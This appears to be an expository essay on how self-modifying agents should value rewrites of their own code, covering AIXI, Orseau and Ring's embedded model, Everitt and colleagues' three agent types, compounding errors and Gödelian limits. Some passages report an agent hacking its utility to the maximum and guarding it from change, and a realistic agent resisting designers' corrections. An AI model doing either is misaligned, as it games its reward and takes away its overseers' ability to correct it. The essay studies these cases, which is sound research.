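# Why a self-modifying agent that models its successors as part of the environment must justify trusting them

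## Agents outside the world and agents inside it

A self-modifying agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions, which can include rewriting its own code. Anyone who models such an agent mathematically must specify what the agent may expect of the program that runs after the rewrite. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, proposed a model in which the world contains the agent, stores its code and runs it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, concluded from this that an agent that sees its future versions as part of the world has to convince itself that they will behave well.

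A program that runs a greenhouse checks the sky every morning and decides whether to water the plants. Tonight it is about to replace its planning code, the part that makes this decision, with a version that someone has offered as an improvement. It could assume that the new code will choose well, or it could treat the code as it treats the rain, as part of the environment whose behaviour it has to work out. The program that acts in its place tomorrow is its successor, even if the code is left unchanged.

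### Observations, actions and expected utility

The controller's observation is the morning sky, cloudy or clear. Its action is to water or to wait. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each observation, so this controller has four policies to choose from. A utility function puts a number on each outcome, here between 0 and 1:

| | Rain follows | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.4 | 0.9 |
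| Wait | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The controller does not know whether it will rain, so it calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose rain follows 70% of cloudy mornings and 10% of clear ones. Under cloud, watering is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55 and waiting is worth 0.76. Under a clear sky, watering is worth 0.85 and waiting 0.28. The best policy is to wait under cloud and water under a clear sky. If both kinds of morning are equally common, that policy has an expected utility of 0.805 a day.

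The general framework has the same parts. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes an agent and an environment that interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's policy can depend on the whole history so far, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards. In Hutter's chess example, the only reward comes at the end of a won game, so an agent that maximised only the next reward would play terribly. To play well, the agent has to look ahead, which means predicting its own later moves.

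*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways of making that prediction. An "ignorant" forecast assumes the agent will keep following its current policy, whatever it has just done to its code. A "realistic" forecast uses the policy that the modification installs. Suppose the new greenhouse code has a bug that swaps the two sky readings, so that it waters under cloud and waits under a clear sky. The new code's true expected utility is 0.415 a day. The ignorant controller expects 0.805 tomorrow with or without the new code, so it has no reason to refuse the update. The realistic controller refuses because it predicts the lower utility.

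### AIXI

The best-known agent in the standard framework is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learner that Hutter developed from 2000 onwards. AIXI does not know its environment. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it sees, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its choice of action in cycle $k$ in one (slightly simplified) line:

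$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)=o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The AIXI equation is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a candidate program for the environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$ on the agent's actions. Only programs whose output matches the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ count, so AIXI drops a program once the history contradicts it. Each remaining program gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A ten-bit program has weight 1/1024, and every further bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the last cycle $m$. To the left of the bracket, the sums average over what the environment might send back, and each "max" picks the best action at its cycle.

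Each "max" sign after the first stands for a decision that AIXI has yet to make, on the assumption that the decision will be the best one available. Hutter states this assumption explicitly when deriving the formula. He includes the rewards of later cycles in the value of an action today, on the premise that the same maximising agent will choose the later actions. Fallenstein and Soares write that AIXI "takes as given" that its future versions will maximise expected utility. The ignorant forecast is therefore part of AIXI's definition, which has no term for a later program that chooses differently.

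Hutter says that a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain would likely improve itself, because improvement helps to increase reward. This is puzzling because AIXI already assumes that its future self will choose perfectly, so a better planner cannot raise the expected reward it computes. A robot with a slow computer and a clumsy planner could plausibly want to upgrade its planner, but its reasons would not be in AIXI's equation.

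Nobody can run AIXI exactly because it is only limit-computable. A program can produce better and better guesses at AIXI's choice, but it can never confirm that the latest guess is final. Hutter offers AIXI as a definition to approximate, and reports that one approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

### Why the picture fails for a physical machine

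Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They share one tape for actions and one for perceptions, and do the rest of their computation on "mutually inaccessible work tapes". The environment can therefore affect what AIXI perceives but cannot access its work tape.

Orseau and Ring compare this arrangement to dualism, the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the physical world. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic and give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy, by contrast, is an embedded agent, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff, and the influence between them is not confined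 to fixed channels. She can also think about herself and change herself, which Alexei never needs to do. AIXI is far from the only dualistic agent. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers typically assume a clean boundary between agent and environment in single-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards.

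Like Emmy, the greenhouse controller is part of the world it acts on. Its code sits on a disk in a damp shed, where the gardener can install an update and a leaking pipe can ruin the hardware. Everitt and colleagues give two more examples, a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The robot changes its future policy on purpose, and the rover does so by accident. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent that ignores such possibilities may tend towards very risky behaviour. They also point out that AIXI cannot, even in principle, predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. AIXI also keeps a perfect record of everything that has happened to it, whereas the controller relies on a log file that anyone with access to the disk can edit.

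The controller is also too small to hold a fully detailed model of the greenhouse, because that model would have to include a model of the controller as large as the controller itself. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". AIXI avoids this problem by being bigger than any world it considers, since the candidate environments are computable and AIXI is not. But this becomes a limitation when the world contains something as powerful as AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that if the environment includes a second AIXI, the true environment falls outside the class that the first one considers. So if AIXI's own successor is placed in the environment as an ordinary object to learn about, AIXI has no correct hypothesis about it.

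It is unclear how much this should count against the standard framework. A theorist can reasonably use a model that nobody could run, and Orseau and Ring call the separation of agent and environment a successful working hypothesis. The failures are also hard to prove. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most obvious repair, which is to let AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules that it uses for its perceptions. If an adversary picks the actions, the repaired agent can fail to learn a trivial environment that echoes each action back. However, a small correction to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment, even against the adversary. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the uncorrected agent would ever choose on its own the actions that cause the failure.

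Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of another variant, reflective AIXI, in which agent and environment have equal computing power. This variant answers the objection about a second AIXI. But because it still has unlimited time to think, they say it is unclear how it treats recursive self-improvement. These repairs may well save the dualistic picture as a theory of prediction, but they do not yet show how an agent should judge its own replacement.

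### Theories, proofs and soundness

The realistic forecast was easy in the greenhouse because the new code was effectively a two-row table. A serious planning program has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, and an agent cannot simulate a successor that thinks for longer than it does. It can still reason about the code in general terms, as a programmer can prove that a sorting routine sorts every list without testing each one. Fallenstein and Soares therefore study agents that reason in formal logic. They concede that logic is a poor tool for the physical world, but it is a natural one for source code, and they expect self-improving systems to use it wherever they need very high confidence.

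A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules of proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a theory of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is much stronger and covers nearly all of ordinary mathematics. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. In PA, the successor of a number is simply the next number, so 1 is the successor of 0, written S0, and 2 is SS0. Two axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). So S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0, which proves that 1 + 1 = 2. A machine can check every step without understanding it, which makes proofs attractive to an agent that doubts its advisers.

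A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements. An agent should not use an inconsistent theory, because under the ordinary rules of logic a contradiction implies everything, including "this rewrite is safe" for every rewrite. Soundness is a stronger requirement, since a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

Proving a statement φ is different from proving that φ is provable. PA can express the claim that φ is provable because Gödel found a way to number statements and proofs, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. Logicians write this claim as □φ, where the box means "is provable in T" for some sufficiently strong theory T such as PA, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. When it matters which theory is meant, they add the theory as a subscript, □<sub>T</sub>φ.

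If T proves φ, then T also proves that φ is provable, written □φ, because checking a finite proof is a calculation simple enough for T to reproduce. Inferring φ from □φ requires an extra premise, □φ → φ, which means that T is sound with respect to φ. People who trust T assume this premise without noticing.

An agent that judges its successor must be more careful. Suppose the new greenhouse code waters only after finding a proof in T that watering is the better choice that morning. The present controller can learn this from the source code, but it does not know which mornings those will be or what the proofs will look like. For any morning on which the successor waters, the controller knows only that T proves that watering is better, written □(watering is better). It still needs to conclude from this that watering is better.

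Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what it can do about this. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PA and ZFC both contain enough. In the box notation, the consistency of T is the statement ¬□(0 = 1), "no proof of 0 = 1 exists". Now put 0 = 1 in place of φ in the extra premise. It becomes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and because T already proves that 0 = 1 is false, this is just another way of writing that T is consistent, as Fallenstein and Soares observe. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own soundness even for this one absurd statement. (Löb's theorem extends the limit to every statement that T does not already prove.)

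The theorem gives no reason to doubt PA, but it does show that a consistent theory can be unsound. Suppose we add to PA the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged theory is also consistent, even though the axiom is false. An agent that reasoned in the enlarged theory would never contradict itself, but it would always believe, falsely, that PA is inconsistent.

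The theorem also restricts only what a theory can prove about itself. ZFC proves that PA is consistent and that every theorem of PA is true of the whole numbers. A controller that reasons in ZFC can therefore supply the missing premise for a successor that reasons in PA, although a controller that reasons in PA cannot, in general, supply it for an exact copy of itself.

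## A successor as one more part of the environment

AIXI's equation leaves out the agent's successor, and Orseau and Ring add it in three stages. First they let a policy specify its own replacement, then they let the environment overwrite that replacement, and finally they have the environment run the agent's code as well.

### A policy that names its replacement

Their starting point combines two older definitions. Shane Legg's measure of intelligence scores a policy by the reward it earns across all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones, and AIXI gets the highest score. An agent is boundedly optimal, in Stuart Russell's sense, if it runs the best program that its particular computer can run in the time available. Under the combined definition, the agent has a fixed number of computing steps per cycle and a fixed amount of memory, which has to hold both its code and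 its working data.

In each cycle, the policy outputs an action and the policy for the next cycle. The greenhouse controller would output "water" together with the full text of tomorrow's program. That text might differ from today's only by a note about this morning's sky. The policy sees only the latest observation, so it has to write anything else it wants to remember into its own code. The value of having policy $\pi_t$ in charge after a history $h$ of actions and observations is

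$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a_t, \pi_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid h a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h a_t o_t) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h a_t o_t)\big]$$

The first sum averages over the policy's possible outputs, which may be random. The second averages over the environment's possible responses, with probabilities given by $\rho$. The bracket contains this cycle's utility $u$, weighted by $\gamma_t$, plus the value of following the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ from then on.

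AIXI's equation has a "max" for every cycle. Here there is only one, outside the formula, which selects the first policy $\pi_1$ with the highest value as the optimal agent. Later policies contribute whatever value they actually achieve. A first policy that installs a bad successor gets a low score, so the best $\pi_1$ tends to install good ones, but this is now a result of the calculation rather than an assumption.

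### An environment that can overwrite it

So far the controller decides alone what runs tomorrow. In a real greenhouse, the gardener may install something else overnight. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already studied agents whose code the environment can read and write, a condition they called "mortality". In the 2012 model, the policy $\pi_t$ only proposes a successor, $\pi'_t$. The environment receives the proposal and returns the policy that will really run, $\pi_{t+1}$:

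$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h\pi_t\pi'_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h\pi_t\pi'_t\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h\pi_t\pi'_t)\big]$$

The history $h$ is now a record of policies and proposals. Actions and observations no longer need separate symbols, because the environment can read the agent's memory and write observations into it. Orseau and Ring call such an agent space-embedded. Its code and memory are in the world, but a separate, unlimited computer still runs the code and returns the result instantly.

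If the environment can read an agent's code, no reinforcement-learning agent can be asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. Orseau and Ring prove this by constructing, for any given agent, an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. An environment that received only the agent's actions could not do this, because it would have to treat two programs alike if they behaved alike.

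The spiteful environment is contrived, and a designer who thinks it very unlikely can more or less ignore it. The result rules out a program that is best in every environment, but a program can still be best on average under a given $\rho$. I think the lesson for successors is that a rewrite that leaves every action unchanged can still change the agent's reward, if something in the world reacts to the code itself.

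A space-embedded agent can at least predict that people will one day update it. AIXI cannot, and neither can the Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself once it has proved that the rewrite will be useful. Orseau and Ring concede that outsiders could offer the Gödel machine new code along with a proof for it to check, but they regard this as a restricted form of external modification. It would not cover someone who installs the code without asking.

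### An environment that also runs the agent

The remaining unrealistic part is the separate computer. In the last stage, the environment computes the agent's proposal too, so the factor $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ gives way to another probability supplied by the environment. Proposal and replacement then come from the same place, and Orseau and Ring merge them into one step. This gives their final definition:

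$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| $\Pi$ | all possible policies, each a complete state of the agent | everything the controller's disk could contain |
| $\pi_{<t}$, $\pi_{1:t}$ | the policies before step $t$, and those up to and including it | the disk's contents on each day so far |
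| $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ | the probability that the next policy is $\pi_t$, given all the earlier ones | how likely tomorrow's disk contents are, after computation, updates and leaks |
| $u(\pi_{1:t})$ | the utility of the history so far, between 0 and 1 | how well the plants are doing |
| $\gamma_t$ | the weight on step $t$; the weights add up to a finite total | how much each day counts |
| $\Pi^{\tilde{l}}$ | the policies of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits | programs short enough for the designer to install |
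| $\pi^*$ | the best first policy | the program the designer should install |

The length limit applies only to the initial program, because the best first policy could otherwise be infinitely long. The program may grow afterwards. The time limit disappears, since the environment determines how much the agent can compute. The agent could also improve the hardware it runs on. According to Orseau and Ring, neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine, as currently defined, can predict or control such effects.

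To illustrate the definition, suppose a designer has two candidate programs for a two-day run in which both days count equally. Program A is the good policy worked out earlier, worth 0.805 a day, but there is a 20% chance that someone replaces it overnight with the buggy version, worth 0.415. Its second day is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.805 + 0.2 × 0.415 = 0.727, and its average is 0.766. Program B uses some of its computing time to check updates, so its decisions are worth only 0.79 a day, but nobody manages to replace it. The designer should install B because its average of 0.79 is higher than A's.

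The designer does all the maximising in this calculation. The second day's program is whatever $\rho$ makes likely, good or bad, and the definition does not guarantee that it maximises anything. Orseau and Ring accept this. In their view, only the processes that define the first program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice, and the programmers are themselves part of the environment. The utility function is part of the definition of $V$ and need not appear in the agent's code.

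Their illustration is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart", and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns can drift in from outside and destroy it. The best first policy is the arrangement of cells whose heart has the longest expected survival, and the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge these patterns to survive. After a few steps, the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may blur or vanish. The symbol $\pi_t$ then refers only to the part of the grid that the utility function takes as input.

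Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory this general. They grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they think it assumes too little to be useful. Orseau and Ring acknowledge a related gap, that we know very little about $\rho$, the universe we live in. They also avoid the problem of self-reference instead of solving it. They define each program's value from the outside, select the program with the highest value, and leave it open whether that program can reason about itself.

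An agent that edits its own code does not have this outside view. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the definition also describes the goal of a self-improving agent choosing its next version. Each evening, the greenhouse controller is in the designer's position, with tomorrow's program as its $\pi_1$. It has to estimate that program's value from inside the greenhouse, using only the computer it runs on.

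### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues worked out what happens when an agent makes this estimate well or badly. Their model is close to Orseau and Ring's first stage. Each action combines something done in the world with the name of the next policy. There are too many policies to name them all, so the agent can install only those with names, such as those that a program text can describe. In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function, and its successor then pursues the new goal. In both versions the agent can make any available modification at any time. This deliberately exaggerates the agent's power, so that a reassuring result also covers agents with less power over themselves.

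They define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value the future. Each adds the utility of the next step to the discounted value of what follows, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}\,]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\,]
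\end{aligned}$$

A hedonistic agent scores each outcome with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents use their present utility function and make the forecasts described earlier. The ignorant forecast appears in the formulas as $V^{\pi}$ and the realistic one as $V^{\pi_{t+1}}$.

Suppose a supplier offers the greenhouse controller a free bag of plant food, with an immediate value of 0.1, if the controller accepts an update. The update changes its goal from keeping plants healthy to saving water. Judged by the controller's current goal, the future is worth 0.7 under the old code and 0.2 under the new code.

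| Agent | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | top marks, since the new goal is met by never watering | 0.7 | accept |
| Ignorant | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.7 | accept |
| Realistic | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.7 | refuse |

In the formal model, a modification brings no reward by itself, and the agent can combine any modification with any action in the world. An ignorant agent is therefore indifferent to a rewrite, and Everitt and colleagues prove that it may or may not make one. But when the supplier offers the bag of plant food as a reward for installing the update, the agent accepts the update.

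The hedonistic agent has an incentive to change its utility function, and Everitt and colleagues prove that its best policy is to install one that gives every outcome the highest score. They describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses the bug to set its utility permanently to 1. After that it has no reason to play well, and in the worst case its only goal is to make sure that nobody changes it back.

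Their main theorem is about the realistic agent. Let $Q_1(h, a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ after history $h$, judged by the original utility function with a realistic forecast. If the first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by this standard, then at every later step, whatever policy $\pi_t$ the agent has installed by then,

$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

The current program's choice is always exactly as good, by the original standard, as the one the first program would have made. The proof is by induction. Suppose today's policy acts optimally, and consider a replacement that would do worse after some possible observation. The agent's beliefs give every observation a positive probability, so installing this replacement has strictly lower expected utility than installing the first policy. An optimal policy would not choose it, so tomorrow's policy also acts optimally, and the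 same argument applies to each later policy.

The theorem doesn't cover situations that the agent expects never to reach, where a successor could behave terribly. It also doesn't stop the chess program from tampering with the board software to make it report a win, because that changes the program's inputs, not its goal. Still, the theorem shows that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself, which improves on Bill Hibbard's earlier result that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified.

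This kind of safety also means that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong utility function. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it may rewrite itself into an agent that no longer learns, because it judges the change by its present goal. It may also remove any built-in tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

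The more serious limitation, for an agent in the controller's position, is that the realistic forecast requires the value of the successor, $V^{\pi_{t+1}}$, which depends on the successor's successor and so on without end. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows the consequences of each modification, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. They also assume that the environment does not react to the agent's code, which excludes Orseau and Ring's spiteful environment. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, likewise limits the reassuring results to direct changes with predictable effects, and distinguishes these from cases where an agent alters its own program, perhaps by accident, through ordinary actions in the world. The theorem therefore identifies the right quantity but does not show how a limited agent could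 calculate it.

### Small errors that grow

A practical agent might hope that a nearly correct calculation is nearly as safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that this can fail badly. They study an ε-optimiser, an agent whose choice is never more than ε worse than the best one in expected discounted utility. If such an agent cannot modify itself, its loss stays within ε. If it can, and the guarantee holds only for the program it starts with, the expected loss at step $t$ can be as large as

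$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The reason is discounting, which shrinks a loss at step $t$ by a factor of $\gamma^{t-1}$ from the point of view of the first step. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε today therefore tolerates a much larger loss later. With γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10 from any given step onwards. If ε = 0.01, the tolerable loss grows to about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44 and the full 10 after 66, by which point the agent may be doing nothing useful.

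Tětek and colleagues prove that this worst case can occur by constructing a chain of policies in which each policy installs the next. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies take the good action, worth 1, and every later one takes the bad action, worth 0. Discounted to the start, the total loss is less than 0.01, so the first policy qualifies as an ε-optimiser.

Errors of knowledge are less dangerous. If an agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong model of the world or too short a time horizon, it loses some utility, but the loss does not grow over time because the agent never makes a change that looks bad by its own nearly correct standards. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility of each step reduces total discounted utility by at most 0.2 out of 10, and an equal error in the agent's predictions reduces it by at most about 1.65.

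With ε set to zero, the same argument gives a simpler proof of Everitt and colleagues' theorem. Tětek and colleagues add that the theorem holds only with probability 1, not for every possible sequence of observations. I doubt this correction matters, because both papers assume a finite set of observations that all have positive probability, so no finite sequence can have probability zero.

The exponential loss hardly matters if discounting expresses what the designers care about, since by their own standard they have lost no more than ε. It is a problem if they added the discount factor for convenience, perhaps because planning for the distant future took too much computing, and do care about year ten. The loss is also a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will deteriorate. They assume that nobody steps in to correct the agent and that it has no explicit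 knowledge of its own fallibility. They leave open whether such knowledge would make it more reluctant to modify itself.

Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concerns a standard guarantee from learning theory, known as PAC ("probably approximately correct"). Under this guarantee, a learner with enough examples will very probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule available to it, whatever process generates the cases. The guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity, roughly the flexibility, of all the rules the agent could ever reach by modifying itself. Without such a limit, the guarantee can disappear even if each upgrade looks sensible. For example, a greenhouse controller that keeps giving itself more flexible forecasting rules could end up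 with one that fits every past morning perfectly but is useless for predicting the next.

### Putting AIXI inside its world

These results come from models in which agent and environment are still largely separate. The work on AIXI variants concerns what an ideal learner can know once it treats itself as part of what it predicts. The variant that predicts its own actions, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, uses a single set of hypotheses for actions and observations. Its own behaviour then becomes evidence about the world, because after it acts, hypotheses that made the action likely gain weight.

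This is why joint AIXI can fail in the echo environment. For some sequence of actions, the probability it gives to a continued run of correct echoes falls towards zero, although the echo never fails. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same run stays above a fixed positive number. Such a sequence has to be uncomputable, but it still matters because AIXI's own choices are uncomputable too. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let an adversary pick the actions.

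Some of the programs that joint AIXI considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. Dividing each probability by their total corrects this, and in deterministic environments the probability of the true next observation then tends to 1. Wyeth and Hutter think that this result probably does not extend to environments that involve chance, but they have not settled the question.

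Joint AIXI only partly addresses the problem of trusting a successor. It treats its past actions as part of the world, but like AIXI, it plans as if its future self will choose well. Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy and has to learn it, and it plans only one step ahead. This brings it closer to a realistic forecast of its future actions, although it treats its policy and its environment as independent.

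*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, of which Hutter is a co-author, goes further. Its agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which specifies the agent's own behaviour, including how it learns, together with everything around it. If the true universe is among those that the agent considers, its predictions converge to the truth, and this covers its own actions as well as its observations. The condition is hard to meet, and ordinary AIXI fails it as soon as its world contains a second AIXI. The paper contains a proof that a suitable set of universes exists, which includes every computable one. (The construction relies on reflective oracles, a device for letting equally powerful agents reason about one another.)

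Such an agent also learns about itself from similar agents, and about them from itself. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions, so the preference for simple hypotheses favours them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Against an exact copy, the agent expects the copy to choose as it does, so it can justify cooperating. An unchanged successor is also a copy, so the same reasoning plausibly gives the agent some grounds for predicting what the successor will do.

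But convergence is guaranteed only in the long run, and only along the events that the agent actually experiences. The greenhouse controller has to decide tonight whether to switch to a program that it has never run and may never run. Its experience from past mornings applies to the new program only as far as that program resembles the old one.

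## One standard for radical change, small change and no change

Fallenstein and Soares think an agent should put a complete redesign and a decision to leave its code alone "on equal footing", and judge both by the same methods. On this view, leaving the code alone also needs justification, even though the controller's record covers a new program only as far as that program resembles the old one.

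### Why doing nothing also installs a successor

In Fallenstein and Soares' model, an action specifies both what the agent does in the world and the internal state it will be in afterwards. "Water the tomatoes and keep the present code" is one action, and "water the tomatoes and install the supplier's code" is another. No action specifies only the watering, because the controller will have some code on its disk tomorrow whatever it does tonight. In Tětek and colleagues' notation, each action is likewise a pair, consisting of something done in the world and the name of the next policy. The agent leaves itself unmodified by naming the policy it is already running, so they need no separate symbol for "no change".

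The second premise is that the value of an action depends on what the successor does. Suppose a contractor is about to replace the greenhouse's sky camera with one that reports cloudy skies as clear and vice versa. The controller knows this, and can either keep its code or install a version that swaps the readings back. If it keeps its code, it will water under cloud and wait under a clear sky, which yields a utility of 0.415 a day. If it installs the new version, its utility will stay at 0.805 a day. A controller that examined only new code would see no danger in keeping its current code, and would lose almost half its utility.

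Many learning programs do not make this comparison. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions under which an agent has reason to preserve its goals, one of which is that it can predict how a self-modification will affect its future policy. Q-learning, a common method in reinforcement learning, does not meet this condition. It estimates an action's value by assuming that the program will take the best available action at every later step, even if the program actually does something else. AIXI makes the same assumption, but Q-learning is used in practice. The second premise is therefore a claim about how an agent should value its actions, and many existing programs do not value them that way.

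The third premise is that the model gives no architecture special status. Fallenstein and Soares' example is a machine that turns itself into a system spread over many computers. Suppose the greenhouse controller replaces itself with forty small processors, one for each bed. Each reads a moisture sensor, opens a valve and exchanges messages with its neighbours, so no single program receives the observation and chooses the action. AIXI's equation cannot assess this change, because every later "max" in it is a choice by the same agent. Orseau and Ring's definition can, at least in principle, because what it scores does not have to keep the structure of an agent.

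Every action leaves some successor in place, and the action's value depends on what that successor does. The controller therefore cannot value any action, including doing nothing, without some estimate of how the successor will behave. Demski and Garrabrant reach the same view. They write that "the future self is not privileged" to an embedded agent, and that building a successor that shares your goals is not deeply different from making sure that your own goals stay the same. They compare this to setting up an organisation that keeps sight of its purpose. Such an organisation takes a risk when it appoints a new director, but also when it keeps the old one for another ten years.

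Putting successors on an equal footing means judging them by the same standard, but some will still be much harder to assess than others. Fallenstein and Soares' formal results do not cover the forty processors. When they model a rewrite, they assume that the successor again makes one observation and chooses one action. They allow that the boundary between agent and environment may break down, but they represent this only by a probability and an expected utility, and they do not say how an agent would work these out. They claim to justify only minor modifications, under certain assumptions about the world.

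### What a good record is worth

Unchanged code has an advantage over the new program because it has already run. Suppose the controller has watered sensibly on 1,000 mornings in a row. If the mornings are alike and independent, a failure rate above about 0.3% a day is hard to believe, because at that rate 1,000 successes in a row would happen only about one time in twenty.

All of this is consistent with the equal-footing argument. A record is evidence about what a successor will do, so it belongs in the estimate with the rest of the evidence. But it is evidence about particular code under particular conditions, and the conditions can change even if the code doesn't. A record of a thousand mornings with the old camera is weak evidence about how the same code will behave on the first morning with the new one. Most of the record can still apply after a small patch, if the controller can show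 that the rest of the program runs as before.

Learning also changes a program at least slightly, since its memory is part of its policy in Orseau and Ring's model. Demski and Garrabrant point out that long-term plans require trust in future selves that have learned and grown a great deal. After a program has learned for some years, the early part of its record may describe a program that made decisions quite differently.

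Some designs favour unchanged code by rule. The Gödel machine switches to a new program only if it can prove that the new program has a strictly higher value. Bill Hibbard defends this requirement in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), arguing that there is no reason to make the effort of a rewrite that brings no improvement. This is a sensible way to break ties, but an agent that subtracts the effort from a rewrite's value would reach the same decision without a special rule. In either case, the agent still has to judge its unchanged self as a successor, because it can't show that the new code is strictly better without predicting that the old code will not do equally well.

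A designer could also penalise every modification. Everitt and colleagues mention this as an easy way to prevent dangerous changes, but they regard it as unnecessary for a realistic agent, since their theorem implies that such an agent is safe from those changes without a penalty. They add that it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only good modifications. In the greenhouse, a blanket penalty above 0.39 a day would do harm by making the controller keep the program that misreads the sky.

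### Whether an agent can vouch for itself

If unchanged code needs a judgement too, the controller has to judge the same program that makes the judgement, which looks circular. A gardener would learn little from a reference a job applicant wrote for herself, because a bad applicant would write one just as warm. Formal theories have the same problem in an extreme form, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is sound.

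An agent's approval of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning is good. Better evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as mathematicians having used the axioms for a century without finding a contradiction. But the equal-footing argument requires the agent's decisions to be consistent with each other, and doesn't need self-approval to count as independent evidence. A controller that waters whenever T proves that watering is better already trusts T with today's plants. If it has no grounds for leaving the same rule in place tomorrow, it is hard to see why it should follow the rule today.

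Even this modest demand is difficult to meet. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) would like an agent to infer that its successor's reasoning is sound because the successor reasons much as the agent does and the agent's own reasoning is sound. They report that this sort of reasoning leads to inconsistency in formal logic.

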